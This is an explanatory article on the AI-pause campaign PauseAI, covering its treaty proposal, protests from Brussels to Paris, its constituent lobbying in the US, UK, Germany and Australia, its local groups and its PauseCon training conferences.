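# PauseAI's move from street protests towards lobbying, local groups and PauseCon training

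## What is PauseAI, and what did it do in its first two years?

PauseAI is a volunteer-based campaign that asks governments for a treaty halting the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software engineer, founded it in Utrecht in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Its members fear that an AI system more capable than people could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. PauseAI became known for small street protests outside AI companies and government summits. From 2024 on, it put more work into lobbying by ordinary voters, local groups and a training conference called PauseCon.

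Meindertsma was 31 and ran a software firm, Ontola, when he started PauseAI. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, traced his worry to a talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 prompted him to open a group on the messaging app Discord, look for people who shared his fears, and put his job on hold. Meaker (2023), in *Safety First*, described him crying every other day and feeling that each goodbye to his parents might be the last. He dropped everything because he thought time was short. He told Khatsenkova (2023), in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, that he saw "a real chance" of someone inventing a superintelligent machine within a couple of months, though nobody did. His most concrete fear was AI that could find unknown security flaws in software and use them to break into power grids or weapons.

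Accounts differ on the month PauseAI was founded. PauseAI's *About Us* and Khatsenkova both give May 2023, but Volpicelli wrote on 24 May that the group had launched a month earlier. Perhaps the Discord group came before the public launch.

PauseAI took its name from an open letter of March 2023, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems. Meindertsma wanted a pause with no fixed length.

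### The treaty demand

PauseAI (2024) set out its demand in detail in a proposal dated October of that year. National leaders would meet at a summit and agree a treaty, which every member state of the United Nations would sign. The treaty would forbid training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed. A model would cross the line if it met any one of three tests:

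- It has more than 10^12 parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- Its training uses more than 10^25 FLOPs, meaning individual arithmetic operations.
- People expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay outside the ban.

Enforcement would fall to a new international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to release a model and to begin any training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example of that size. This is a thousandth of the first threshold above, so many models far too small for the ban would still need approval. To catch secret training, inspectors could track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and chip factories, trace payments and reward whistleblowers.

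All of this depends on training being hard to hide. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia processors costing $10,000 each, a total of $250 million. A few companies design and manufacture nearly all such chips, so a government that monitors those companies can find out who has enough processors for a dangerous training run, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

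PauseAI concedes that this will not hold forever. In its proposal, it predicts that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It suggests responding with limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on the progress of computer chips. These limits are much more drastic than a ban that affects a handful of companies. They look like the weakest part of the plan, because a training method can be shared as a short text, which is harder to track than chips.

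The pause would end when developers know how to build such systems safely and when the systems would be under democratic control. Podcast host Spencer Greenberg pressed Meindertsma on the first condition in the Clearer Thinking episode *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024). Meindertsma's standard was "provably safe" AI, meaning a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. He admitted that he did not know how to build such a system or exactly how to define one, and he was not convinced that anyone could build it. Greenberg objected that AI companies would find this frustratingly vague. Meindertsma agreed that it was vague, but replied that politicians can lift a pause whenever they choose, whereas nobody can undo the arrival of superhuman AI. This is a reasonable argument for a pause, but it leaves largely unclear what a company would have to show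 to resume development.

In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement, which more than 700 people had signed. PauseAI explained in its newsletter that some readers had taken the word as a prediction that the pause would be short. It added that its position had not changed and that signatories could withdraw their names. The earlier record supports the claim that its position had not changed. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI had already accepted that the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) might be unsolvable, and said that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. The headline demand of that version did not contain the word "temporary". The word appears in the version that PauseAI (2025) dated 4 February, which also dropped GPT-4 from the headline and asked for a pause on "the most powerful general AI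 systems".

### PauseAI Global, PauseAI US and PauseAI UK

Three organisations with nearly the same name did the work described here. PauseAI Global, the international one, is a Dutch foundation listed in PauseAI's *Legal information* as Stichting PauseAI, of Utrecht. It manages the main website and social media accounts. According to PauseAI, national groups set strategy for their own countries and typically have their own legal entity. Meindertsma now chairs PauseAI Global's board, and Maxime Fournes is its chief executive.

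PauseAI US is a separate American organisation with its own leadership, funds and approach. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, founded it and runs it. It registered in California on 24 January 2024. The two organisations are easy to confuse because PauseAI Global has listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters, but she does not answer to PauseAI Global as a chapter leader would. Relations later broke down, and by September 2026 the forum LessWrong had a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

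PauseAI UK was much more closely tied to PauseAI Global. It has been a company since 28 December 2023, but Joseph Miller, who leads it, wrote that PauseAI Global had covered all of its staff costs and other expenses to date. He put PauseAI UK's total costs at around £100,000 a year. The money from PauseAI Global would last until the middle of 2026, and PauseAI UK would then have to raise its own.

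PauseAI Global's finances also changed. In May 2023 the group told Volpicelli that it had no sponsors or interest groups behind it. In September 2025 it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which by April 2026 was its largest single funder, according to Goldman.

### The protests, from Brussels to Paris

On 23 May 2023 a handful of members stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels while the company hosted an event on AI. PauseAI chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was, in the group's view, well placed to support a pause. But PauseAI (2023) addressed its main demand to governments, and the European Union in particular, calling on them to organise a summit on the dangers of AI and to pause development. The group argued in its press release that only an international agreement would work, because companies would not give up their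 competitive position voluntarily and countries had reasons not to be the first to pause.

PauseAI's official history describes Brussels as its first public action, and Meindertsma has called it the very first protest. But PauseAI's own early list of protests places volunteers outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Volpicelli also mentioned both cities. According to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, Miller and a fellow campaigner, Alistair Stewart, set up a table at the first British protest, outside DeepMind, and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies.

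More protests followed that summer, including ones at the United Nations building in New York and in London's Parliament Square. Meanwhile, the British government announced that it would host a summit on AI safety. Persuading one government to do this had been PauseAI's primary goal. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* dates the announcement to "just 5 weeks" after the group's first protest, but it came on 7 June 2023, less than three weeks after the earliest protest on PauseAI's list. The order of events is not evidence that the protests led to the announcement, and by June far better-known people were also pressing for a summit.

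When the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, PauseAI protested outside. It now wanted the governments inside to agree to a binding treaty to pause frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Instead, 28 countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risks of AI, including problems of control. PauseAI considered the declaration an important first step but "far from enough".

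On 12 February 2024, protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters approached employees leaving work and pleaded with engineers to quit, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. They wanted OpenAI to stop working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that surpass human intelligence, and to take on no more military work. A month earlier, the company had deleted a restriction on military uses from its policy. PauseAI Global counts this protest among its own milestones, but PauseAI US did most of the organising, according to the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged*. PauseAI US worked with a group called No AGI, run by Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded the more confrontational Stop AI.

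By the spring of 2024 the novelty had worn off. Meindertsma told Greenberg that journalists had covered the first protests well and that later ones got almost no coverage. The next action was therefore a bigger one. On 13 May 2024, a week before the second AI summit, in Seoul, PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries. PauseAI (2024) had a separate request for each audience:

- Policymakers should forbid companies to build a superintelligence, with rules that apply before training starts.
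- Companies should say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.
- Delegates to the summit should put safety ahead of economic growth.

At protests, the demand was looser. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, described it as a freeze on new models until companies agreed to thorough safety testing, a much easier condition to meet than a guarantee of safety. The London protesters she met outside the government's technology department also complained about lost freelance work and companies training AI on other people's writing.

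The third summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its organisers filled the agenda with topics such as the future of work, innovation and culture, leaving very little time for safety. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* announced protests in eighteen cities, from Trondheim to Kinshasa, between 7 and 11 February. PauseAI asked the organisers and national delegations to make safety the focus of the meeting, to work together on treaties against serious and existential risks, and to plan international bodies that could enforce them. National groups added requests to their own governments. In London, Miller called for British leadership on AI safety, and the notice for *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia* urged the Australian government to "lead by example".

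PauseAI's immediate request became more modest in one respect over these two years. In 2023 it asked for a summit and got one within months, but in 2025 it had to ask that a summit on AI address safety at all. Except for those outside OpenAI, its protests were mainly meant to influence politicians, even when they took place outside a company.

### Writing to politicians

PauseAI also approached those politicians directly from the start. Meindertsma told Volpicelli in May 2023 that he wanted to get people "to contact their politicians". He had an appointment with a European Commission cabinet official on the day of the Brussels protest, but it was later postponed. Three weeks after the protest, Khatsenkova described PauseAI as a group trying to lobby the European Union.

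Meindertsma wrote a web tool, PauseAI's *Email Builder*, to make such contact easier for volunteers. The user first chooses a recipient, who can be someone likely to attend the next summit, someone with a record of acting on new technology, or the user's own representative. The user then picks a concern about AI and an action to request, such as preparing for the summit, holding a debate or agreeing to a meeting. The tool drafts a letter, and the user adds names and, ideally, a personal reason for writing and some local news.

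In the draft, the sender thanks the politician for earlier work, then warns of the risk of extinction, citing a claim that half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The sender argues that neither companies nor countries will stop on their own, and closes by asking the politician to work towards treaty negotiations, with some mechanism for halting dangerous training runs. PauseAI recommends email because few people write, so a letter stands out, and because a politician who has not yet taken a position can answer in private.

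Meindertsma also gave several workshops on writing to representatives, and he has said that he spent far more time on emails and meetings than on protests. Neither the workshops nor the tool's launch has a firm date. At least part of the draft letter's text dates from May 2023, because it repeats passages from that month's Brussels press release, but the letter also includes much newer figures. The tool existed by February 2025, when PauseAI's *Lobby tips* directed readers to it and advised them to find one political champion in each country and learn whose opinion that person trusts. That month Jan-Erik Vinje (2025), a Norwegian volunteer, invited people who had signed PauseAI's petition on the Paris summit to join volunteers who "protest, petition and write to politicians".

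## How does PauseAI lobby politicians, and what have its campaigns achieved?

PauseAI mostly relies on constituent lobbying, in which voters write to, call or meet the politicians who represent them. PauseAI US also employs a lobbyist, Felix De Simone. PauseAI Global had no lobbyist in late 2024, when Elmore told a prospective donor to PauseAI US that the international group did "only sporadic one-off lobbying projects". Elmore was seeking the donation herself and admitted her bias, but PauseAI Global did have very few staff. It announced in its November 2025 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, that its first full-time employee was leaving after a year.

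### How a volunteer gets a meeting

De Simone set out the method in PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, which he wrote for people who have never lobbied. Any American citizen can ask to meet three congressional offices, those of their representative and their two senators. The volunteer looks up the politician by postcode and fills in a meeting request form on the politician's website, or emails or calls if there is no form. If the office hasn't replied after two weeks, the volunteer should call. De Simone advises allowing four to six weeks between the first request and the meeting.

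Members of Congress have staff in Washington and in their home districts. De Simone would rather volunteers met the Washington staff online than the district staff in person, because Washington staff work on policy while district staff mostly help constituents with individual problems. Before the meeting, the volunteer finds out what the politician has said about AI, which committees they sit on and which bills they have backed. A politician who cares about labour might respond to concerns about job losses, and one who cares about national security might respond to concerns about hostile groups misusing AI.

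The volunteer will probably meet an aide, not the politician. De Simone's sample agenda fills half an hour:

- Introductions take five minutes.
- The volunteer spends ten minutes explaining the problem and why it matters to them personally. De Simone's example is a parent frightened for a child's future.
- The volunteer then makes a specific request, such as co-sponsoring a named bill, and discusses it for five minutes.
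- The last ten minutes go on questions about the politician's priorities and what else is happening in Congress.

The aide will usually promise only to pass the request on, so the follow-up is important. The volunteer sends thanks immediately, repeats the request by email two weeks later and, if it seems useful, asks for another meeting after four weeks or more. If a vote is coming, the first meeting should be at least one or two weeks before it.

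The sample request in the guide is for mandatory outside testing of powerful AI systems, not for a pause. This is sensible, since an office can more easily back a bill than a treaty that does not yet exist. But a count of PauseAI's meetings may therefore include offices that were never asked to support a pause.

Letters and calls take less time, but volunteers get mixed advice on what to say in them. De Simone recommends a personal story. PauseAI Phoenix's *Grassroots action workshop* told volunteers in Arizona that lobbying is "a numbers game", in which the total number of calls and emails matters more than the exact wording. Congressional aides have often said they prefer messages constituents write themselves, and form letters may do harm. The Phoenix advice is probably right about a yes-or-no vote, where an office keeps a tally, but less so about an issue the office has never considered.

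### De Simone's first months in Washington

De Simone came from environmental campaigning. He had met with about 60 state legislative offices in Massachusetts and California for campaigns that ended with new laws on clean energy and pollinators. He began work in Washington in August 2024. That November, in the comments on a fundraising appeal by PauseAI US (2024), he reported having spoken to 16 congressional offices. He had chosen members of both parties, especially those on committees dealing with science, commerce and AI. He planned to speak to more than 50 other offices over the next six months and to brief dozens of aides on extinction risk, a pause and international coordination.

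It is unclear whether De Simone reached the target of 50 meetings. On an undated donation page, PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. The meeting total is well above the target, but PauseAI US does not separate De Simone's meetings from those of volunteers or say how many took place by May 2025. The total may also include meetings from the Washington conference on grassroots lobbying that PauseAI US announced for April 2026.

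Donors asked what one more lobbyist could add when groups such as the Center for AI Safety were already talking to Congress. De Simone replied that the others concentrated on domestic regulation, while he argued for a treaty. The obstacle was the "arms race" argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China does. He wanted policymakers to accept that everyone loses if anyone builds a superintelligence, and that countries can coordinate to prevent it. He therefore described the technology as a "doomsday device" rather than a weapon that its first owner would control. To show that a treaty was feasible, he pointed to nuclear non-proliferation agreements and to inspection methods like those in PauseAI's treaty proposal.

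The argument depends mostly on the first of these claims. An aide who believes that American companies could keep a superintelligence under control still has a reason to race, however good the inspections are. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it seems, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their weapons, whereas a pause would restrict the countries that are ahead in AI.

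De Simone found offices more receptive than one might expect to the idea that people could lose control of AI, and "even occasionally" to a pause. He wrote that they often had not heard of the danger before he raised it. That is a good reason to have someone in Washington, but his account is weak evidence of persuasion, because he was writing to possible donors and he warns volunteers in his own guide that aides rarely commit to anything.

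The law also limited how much PauseAI US, as a charity, could spend on lobbying. The group roughly estimated this limit at 20% of its budget. It had applied to set up a second organisation, PauseAI US Action Fund, to raise money that would not be subject to it.

PauseAI DC, a local group, planned the *DC March for an AI Treaty*, a walk from the Capitol to the State Department to demand that treaty negotiations begin. The event page lists seven people as having attended.

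### Letters for California's SB 1047

De Simone's first campaign for a bill was for California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions against them. He ran online workshops in which volunteers emailed and called members of the state Assembly and Senate during the hearings. PauseAI US did not say how many took part.

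The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. PauseAI US was one of many supporters and has given no example of a legislator whose vote it changed. The group then began working with the law professor Gabriel Weil on a ballot initiative that would hold AI developers strictly liable for harm, hoping to put it to California's voters in 2026. The initiative would not have needed the governor's approval, but it needed funders, and the group had not yet found them.

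De Simone used the same workshops for the treaty. Volunteers wrote to attendees of an AI safety conference in the United States and expressed hope for a global pause.

### The calls against preemption

In May 2025, a US House committee added a clause to the Republican budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption. PauseAI US asked supporters to call and email both their senators, then Budget Committee members and Senate leaders. It also asked them to keep calling their own senators every day until the clause was removed.

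Callers were to ask for a point of order under the Byrd Rule, which keeps measures unrelated to the budget out of budget bills. One reader of the appeal warned that daily calls about procedure might not change anyone's mind and that arguments about substance could work better, even with conservatives who care about states' rights.

The procedural argument was not enough to remove the clause from the bill. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58*, senators rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian then ruled that it could stay if it affected only $500 million of new funds, and not the $42.45 billion Congress had already provided. This made the clause much weaker, because a state could decide that regulating AI was worth losing the money.

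Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed with fellow Republican Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of creators' likenesses. The legal group LawAI then published an analysis suggesting the exemptions might not work, and other advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, allies of President Trump, reportedly called Blackburn's office. She dropped the deal and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July.

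The margin is misleading, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost. The technology policy analyst Neil Chilson said that Republican leaders had arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite their party, and that the real contest had been very close.

PauseAI US later told supporters that the clause had failed "thanks to public outcry". In an appeal for money to buy campaigning software, it wrote that 500 of its supporters' calls had gone towards "successfully preventing" preemption. Callers reported their own calls through an online form, so the true number may be higher. The appeal has no date, and some of the calls may have been part of a second campaign that November.

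Other groups worked on a much larger scale. Issue One, which campaigns on democracy and technology, said it had mobilised more than 60,000 people and helped unite over 30 organisations. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* lists 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups among the moratorium's opponents. A call takes more effort than a signature, so 500 calls count for more than the comparison with 60,000 advocates suggests. Still, if all 500 had gone to the Senate, each senator would have received an average of five.

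PauseAI US cited research in a letter-writing invitation suggesting that even a handful of letters can influence a congressional office. That seems most plausible when an issue is quiet and the politician is undecided, which was not the case here. PauseAI US contributed to the public opposition, but there is no evidence in the record that the clause would have survived without it. Transformer gave most of the credit on the AI safety side to Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI. It also doubted that this was much of a victory for AI safety, since Blackburn had been willing to accept the ban as long as it spared child protection. Transformer thought a ban covering only laws against extreme risks would have passed.

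The second campaign began on 18 November 2025, after news that preemption might go into the annual defence bill. PauseAI US held three one-hour online sessions that week to teach volunteers how to call Congress and which members of the armed services committees to contact. Two weeks later, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Opponents of preemption again included child-safety groups, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders. PauseAI US gave no separate number of calls for this campaign, so its contribution is even harder to judge than in the summer.

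Neither victory ended the push for preemption. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to review state AI laws and potentially challenge them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By June 2026 preemption was back in a House bill, and Demand Progress announced another joint letter against it in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Both campaigns defended states' power to regulate AI, which keeps laws like SB 1047 possible but does not by itself slow AI development.

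### Google DeepMind and the British Parliament

PauseAI UK achieved more, perhaps because it chose a narrower target. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test its models and be open about how it did so, including any role for governments. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a testing report. A month later it published a short account of internal tests, then added a mention of unnamed external testers. When *Fortune* asked whether governments had been involved, Google would not answer.

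On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Its sign-up page listed 100 people as going, and the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed took part. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) asks the company to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state which government agencies and outside organisations test each model, and when.

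The group then took the same complaint to Parliament. PauseAI UK's members emailed their MPs asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, has 63 signatories from more than ten parties. TIME, which first reported the story, and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) both give the number as 60. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

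The clearest result was that Google told *TIME* it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, only after releasing it to the public. Google also named three outside testers. This answered much of the third demand for that one model, after *Fortune* had failed to get an answer. The letter prompted the question, so PauseAI UK deserves some credit for the disclosure.

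The letter may also have helped persuade Google to give the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, but this is harder to assess. Google gave that access a couple of months after the letter, and Miller has drawn attention to the timing without claiming outright that the letter was the cause. The timing alone cannot show that the letter helped, because Google had already made public commitments, and both journalists and the institute had their own reasons to press for earlier access. Early access also falls short of what the protesters demanded, which was public information about testing.

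In October PauseAI UK held a screening in Parliament of Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047. The government had delayed its own AI bill, and Miller used the screening to talk about the industry lobbying such a bill could face. PauseAI reported in its newsletter that "volunteers and MPs" had attended. When Trazzi later asked for numbers, Miller said the audience from Parliament was two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff.

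A debate on AI safety followed in December in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on legislation. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Several signatories of the DeepMind letter spoke, and Miller believes Mohamed, Ben Lake and Shockat Adam used the group's notes.

The work with Mohamed went furthest. When Parliament selected him to ask oral questions, he asked PauseAI UK for suggestions, and he tabled one of its amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The group's proposed changes included a way to notify the AI Security Institute of cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. Lake stayed in touch but did not table an amendment. When Miller described this in 2026, the group was still looking for MPs to co-sign Mohamed's proposal, and an amendment from a single independent MP has little chance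 without government support. Even so, PauseAI's advice to find one political champion in each country had led to proposed legislation, unlike its larger American campaigns.

ControlAI, an organisation that lobbies against superintelligence, was also courting these politicians. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* describes its separate campaign, which had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. Browne was a leading figure in that campaign too. Some of PauseAI UK's signatories therefore probably needed little persuading.

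### Germany, Australia and the email tool

According to PauseAI Global, PauseAI Germany has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, on the risk of human extinction from AI. The group also wrote a statement, signed by 152 professors, urging the government to support "red lines", meaning limits that AI developers must not cross. A newsletter of the weekly *Die Zeit* covered the statement. The briefings reached far more politicians than the London screening, but PauseAI Global mentions no vote, question or change of government position resulting from them.

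In Australia the work depended more on individuals. A maths teacher who co-founded PauseAI Australia began contacting politicians in early 2025. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a 2026 funding appeal from PauseAI Global, he wrote that direct communication with people "actually works". He accepted that fifty people close to politicians would be much more effective than he was, but as far as he could tell, no such people were raising the subject.

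In 2026, PauseAI Global contributed Activoice, a tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Each national group chooses its own targets. The first campaign to use Activoice concerned that year's AI summit in India. PauseAI Global reported that twelve national groups took part, and that supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and added thousands of signatures to a petition. PauseAI France estimated that its supporters sent more than 1,000 emails in a later campaign about AI and jobs.

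PauseAI Global had no way of counting participants before Activoice, so these are its first real figures for letter-writing. It considered the India campaign a successful test of its infrastructure, which is fair, but did not report any effect on the summit. An email that takes less than a minute to send is also weaker evidence to a politician of the sender's commitment than a letter with a personal story. Replies would be a better measure than emails sent, and in mid-2026 PauseAI Global was still setting up a database to record them.

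## How do the local groups and PauseCon work?

PauseAI relies on local groups to find and train people to write letters and attend meetings. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, who works in IT automation, has described lobbying without much help. The volunteer spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician. It led to a meeting, but the politician's aide said that AI policy wasn't their department and that no constituent had ever raised the subject. The volunteer left "confused and demoralised". PauseAI Australia now shares sample emails, compares the replies they get, and can send an experienced member to a first meeting.

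### Starting a local group and keeping it alive

In its organising guide, PauseAI tells new organisers to set up a chat group, list it on PauseAI's Discord server and find a partner. They should then recruit friends and colleagues, hand out flyers, and approach environmental groups, labour organisations and university professors. Each new volunteer should get a one-to-one conversation and a defined role, such as writing to local newspapers or booking meetings with politicians. The guide also recommends drinks and game nights, because volunteers who like each other work better together.

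The guide's sample messages vary with the audience. Climate campaigners read that training AI takes vast amounts of energy. Professors read about "dangerous and unethical misuses" of AI, with no mention of extinction. Tailoring the messages probably brings in more people, but some of them will care about something other than extinction, PauseAI's main concern. The maths teacher who co-founded PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

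PauseAI Germany is more hands-on. A volunteer offers to lead a group, or PauseAI Germany finds a leader through AI safety groups or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A volunteer who works full time on local groups plans a first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other groups, and PauseAI Germany tracks its performance against a set of measures.

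PauseAI Germany also makes sure that a local group can survive if its leader leaves. Young groups often depend on one or two people, and PauseAI Global has acknowledged that groups sometimes ended when those people got busy or moved away. PauseAI Germany offers topics and activities for meetings, but local volunteers often try their own ideas, and the national group can repeat the successful ones elsewhere. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on a full-time volunteer, and few countries will have someone who can do that much unpaid work.

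PauseAI UK launches a group in a city only once there are enough enthusiastic volunteers there. It built an online platform, Catalyse, where volunteers pick up tasks on existing projects or start their own projects. PauseAI US has advertised for local leaders to build relationships with activist groups and local media, and has offered a summer internship with regular training for people who want something more structured.

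### The sample campaign plan

PauseAI's guide warns against acting without a plan and gives an American example. The goal is to get the organiser's representative and two senators to publicly support a treaty establishing a moratorium on frontier AI. The plan assumes that politicians respond to highly visible causes with strong public pressure behind them, so it combines publicity with direct lobbying:

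- Volunteers publish 10 opinion pieces and letters in local newspapers.
- Constituents make 50 phone calls and send 50 letters to their congressional offices.
- The group holds talks and protests designed to attract media coverage.
- Volunteers meet congressional staff and present PauseAI's proposals.

The targets are low enough for a small group to reach. But they measure effort, so a group could meet them all without changing any politician's position. The goal itself, getting the three politicians to support a treaty, is easy to check because their support would be public.

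### How many groups are there?

PauseAI's newsletters reported national groups in 13 countries in September 2025 and 15 in November. The November newsletter listed four recently formed groups, in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India. The total rose by only two, so either two of these groups were already counted in September or two older groups had dropped out.

By mid-2026 PauseAI Global counted more than fifteen national groups. It also wrote that it had not yet built an organised presence in Asia, even though India had been on the November list, so the count seems to include groups that are listed but barely organised. The twelve national groups that took part in the campaign on the India summit are a better measure of activity.

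Growth was faster in the United States, where PauseAI US went from groups in nine cities in 2025 to more than 50 local groups in 25 states by May 2026. A volunteer at its Washington conference in April 2026 put the number at about 30, with a goal of about 75 by the end of the year. The conference may have prompted many new groups to form, or the volunteer's figure may have been out of date. Neither total shows how many groups meet regularly.

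Evidence of activity is stronger for France and Britain. By mid-2026, PauseAI France had more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and had launched ten local groups since December. Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who each did more than three hours of organising a month, and perhaps 100 people who would turn up fairly reliably when asked. These numbers are much smaller than the 2,000 or more members PauseAI lists on its Discord server, which anyone can easily join.

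### PauseCon London, June 2025

PauseAI Global created PauseCon to turn volunteers into organisers, and PauseAI UK ran the first one on its behalf. On 28 and 29 June 2025, volunteers trained in community building, social media and digital organising. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* lists speakers including Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Attendees also handed out flyers, and the protest outside Google DeepMind followed on 30 June.

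The event page lists 96 attendees, but PauseAI's newsletter reported over 50, and Miller later said around 60. The lower figures are more believable, partly because the organisers had more reason to exaggerate attendance than to understate it. The page probably counts everyone who registered, and some of them may have come only for the protest.

Miller said the conference gave PauseAI Germany "renewed purpose" before it organised its statement by professors. The conference also inspired another volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to initiate and fund the next PauseCon, in Brussels.

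### Brussels and the European Parliament, February 2026

PauseAI Global moved the Brussels conference from December 2025 to 21–23 February because several attendees and speakers couldn't come so close to Christmas. The new dates also suited Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. PauseAI UK again ran the training, which took up the first two days. According to PauseAI Global, about eighty people from fifteen countries took part.

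On the third day they co-hosted a public conference inside the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the Parliament (MEP). Russell gave the main speech, and the panellists came from four political families. PauseAI UK listed Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. Eight MEPs attended, along with aides and journalists. PauseAI also called a demonstration outside the building that day to ask the European Union to begin negotiating a pause treaty.

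The most promising response came from Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, but accounts differ on what he proposed. According to PauseAI Global, he suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development once systems pass certain capability thresholds. PauseAI UK wrote that he said the code could be extended to cover AI that companies use internally. He may have said both. Limits on development would be much closer to a pause, since rules on internal use could still let companies train more powerful models. Another MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support.

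The training had clearer results. PauseAI Global reported that within weeks attendees had founded PauseAI Belgium, launched large AI safety events in Czechia and begun exploring lawsuits over governments' neglect of AI risk. PauseAI Germany gained another full-time organiser. One software developer wrote that he first met people in real life who shared his fears at the conference. He had quit his job and had been volunteering full time since March. Several other attendees later met their own MEPs.

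### Washington, April 2026

PauseAI US organised its own PauseCon, with a different purpose from PauseAI Global's conferences. It advertised the event as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying, from 11 to 14 April. Participants would learn how to lobby and then visit all of their own congressional offices.

An attendee from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, described the programme. Volunteers made signs and heard from organisers in cities including Boise and Anchorage. One organiser had talked to people queuing for a music festival, and another had contacted his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded it. Elmore gave a talk calling for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", but the lobbying workshop taught volunteers to be polite and professional in conversation.

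Volunteers were to begin by asking each office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development and to speak publicly about extinction risk. If that was too much for an office, they could ask it to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill. Members of relevant committees received further requests, such as a hearing on a possible treaty. The opening request was bolder than the sample request in De Simone's lobbying guide, and it raised a pause directly with politicians' staff.

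It is unclear how many meetings took place. The attendee wrote that De Simone had arranged meetings for at least sixty people, but some volunteers may have shared a meeting or gone to several. De Simone gave no total in *A future worth fighting for*, mentioning only "dozens of citizen advocates from 18 states". Those states have 36 senators, and sixty people have at most sixty representatives, so the volunteers probably visited fewer than 100 different offices. They couldn't get appointments everywhere, and sometimes dropped in to leave material and collect contact details.

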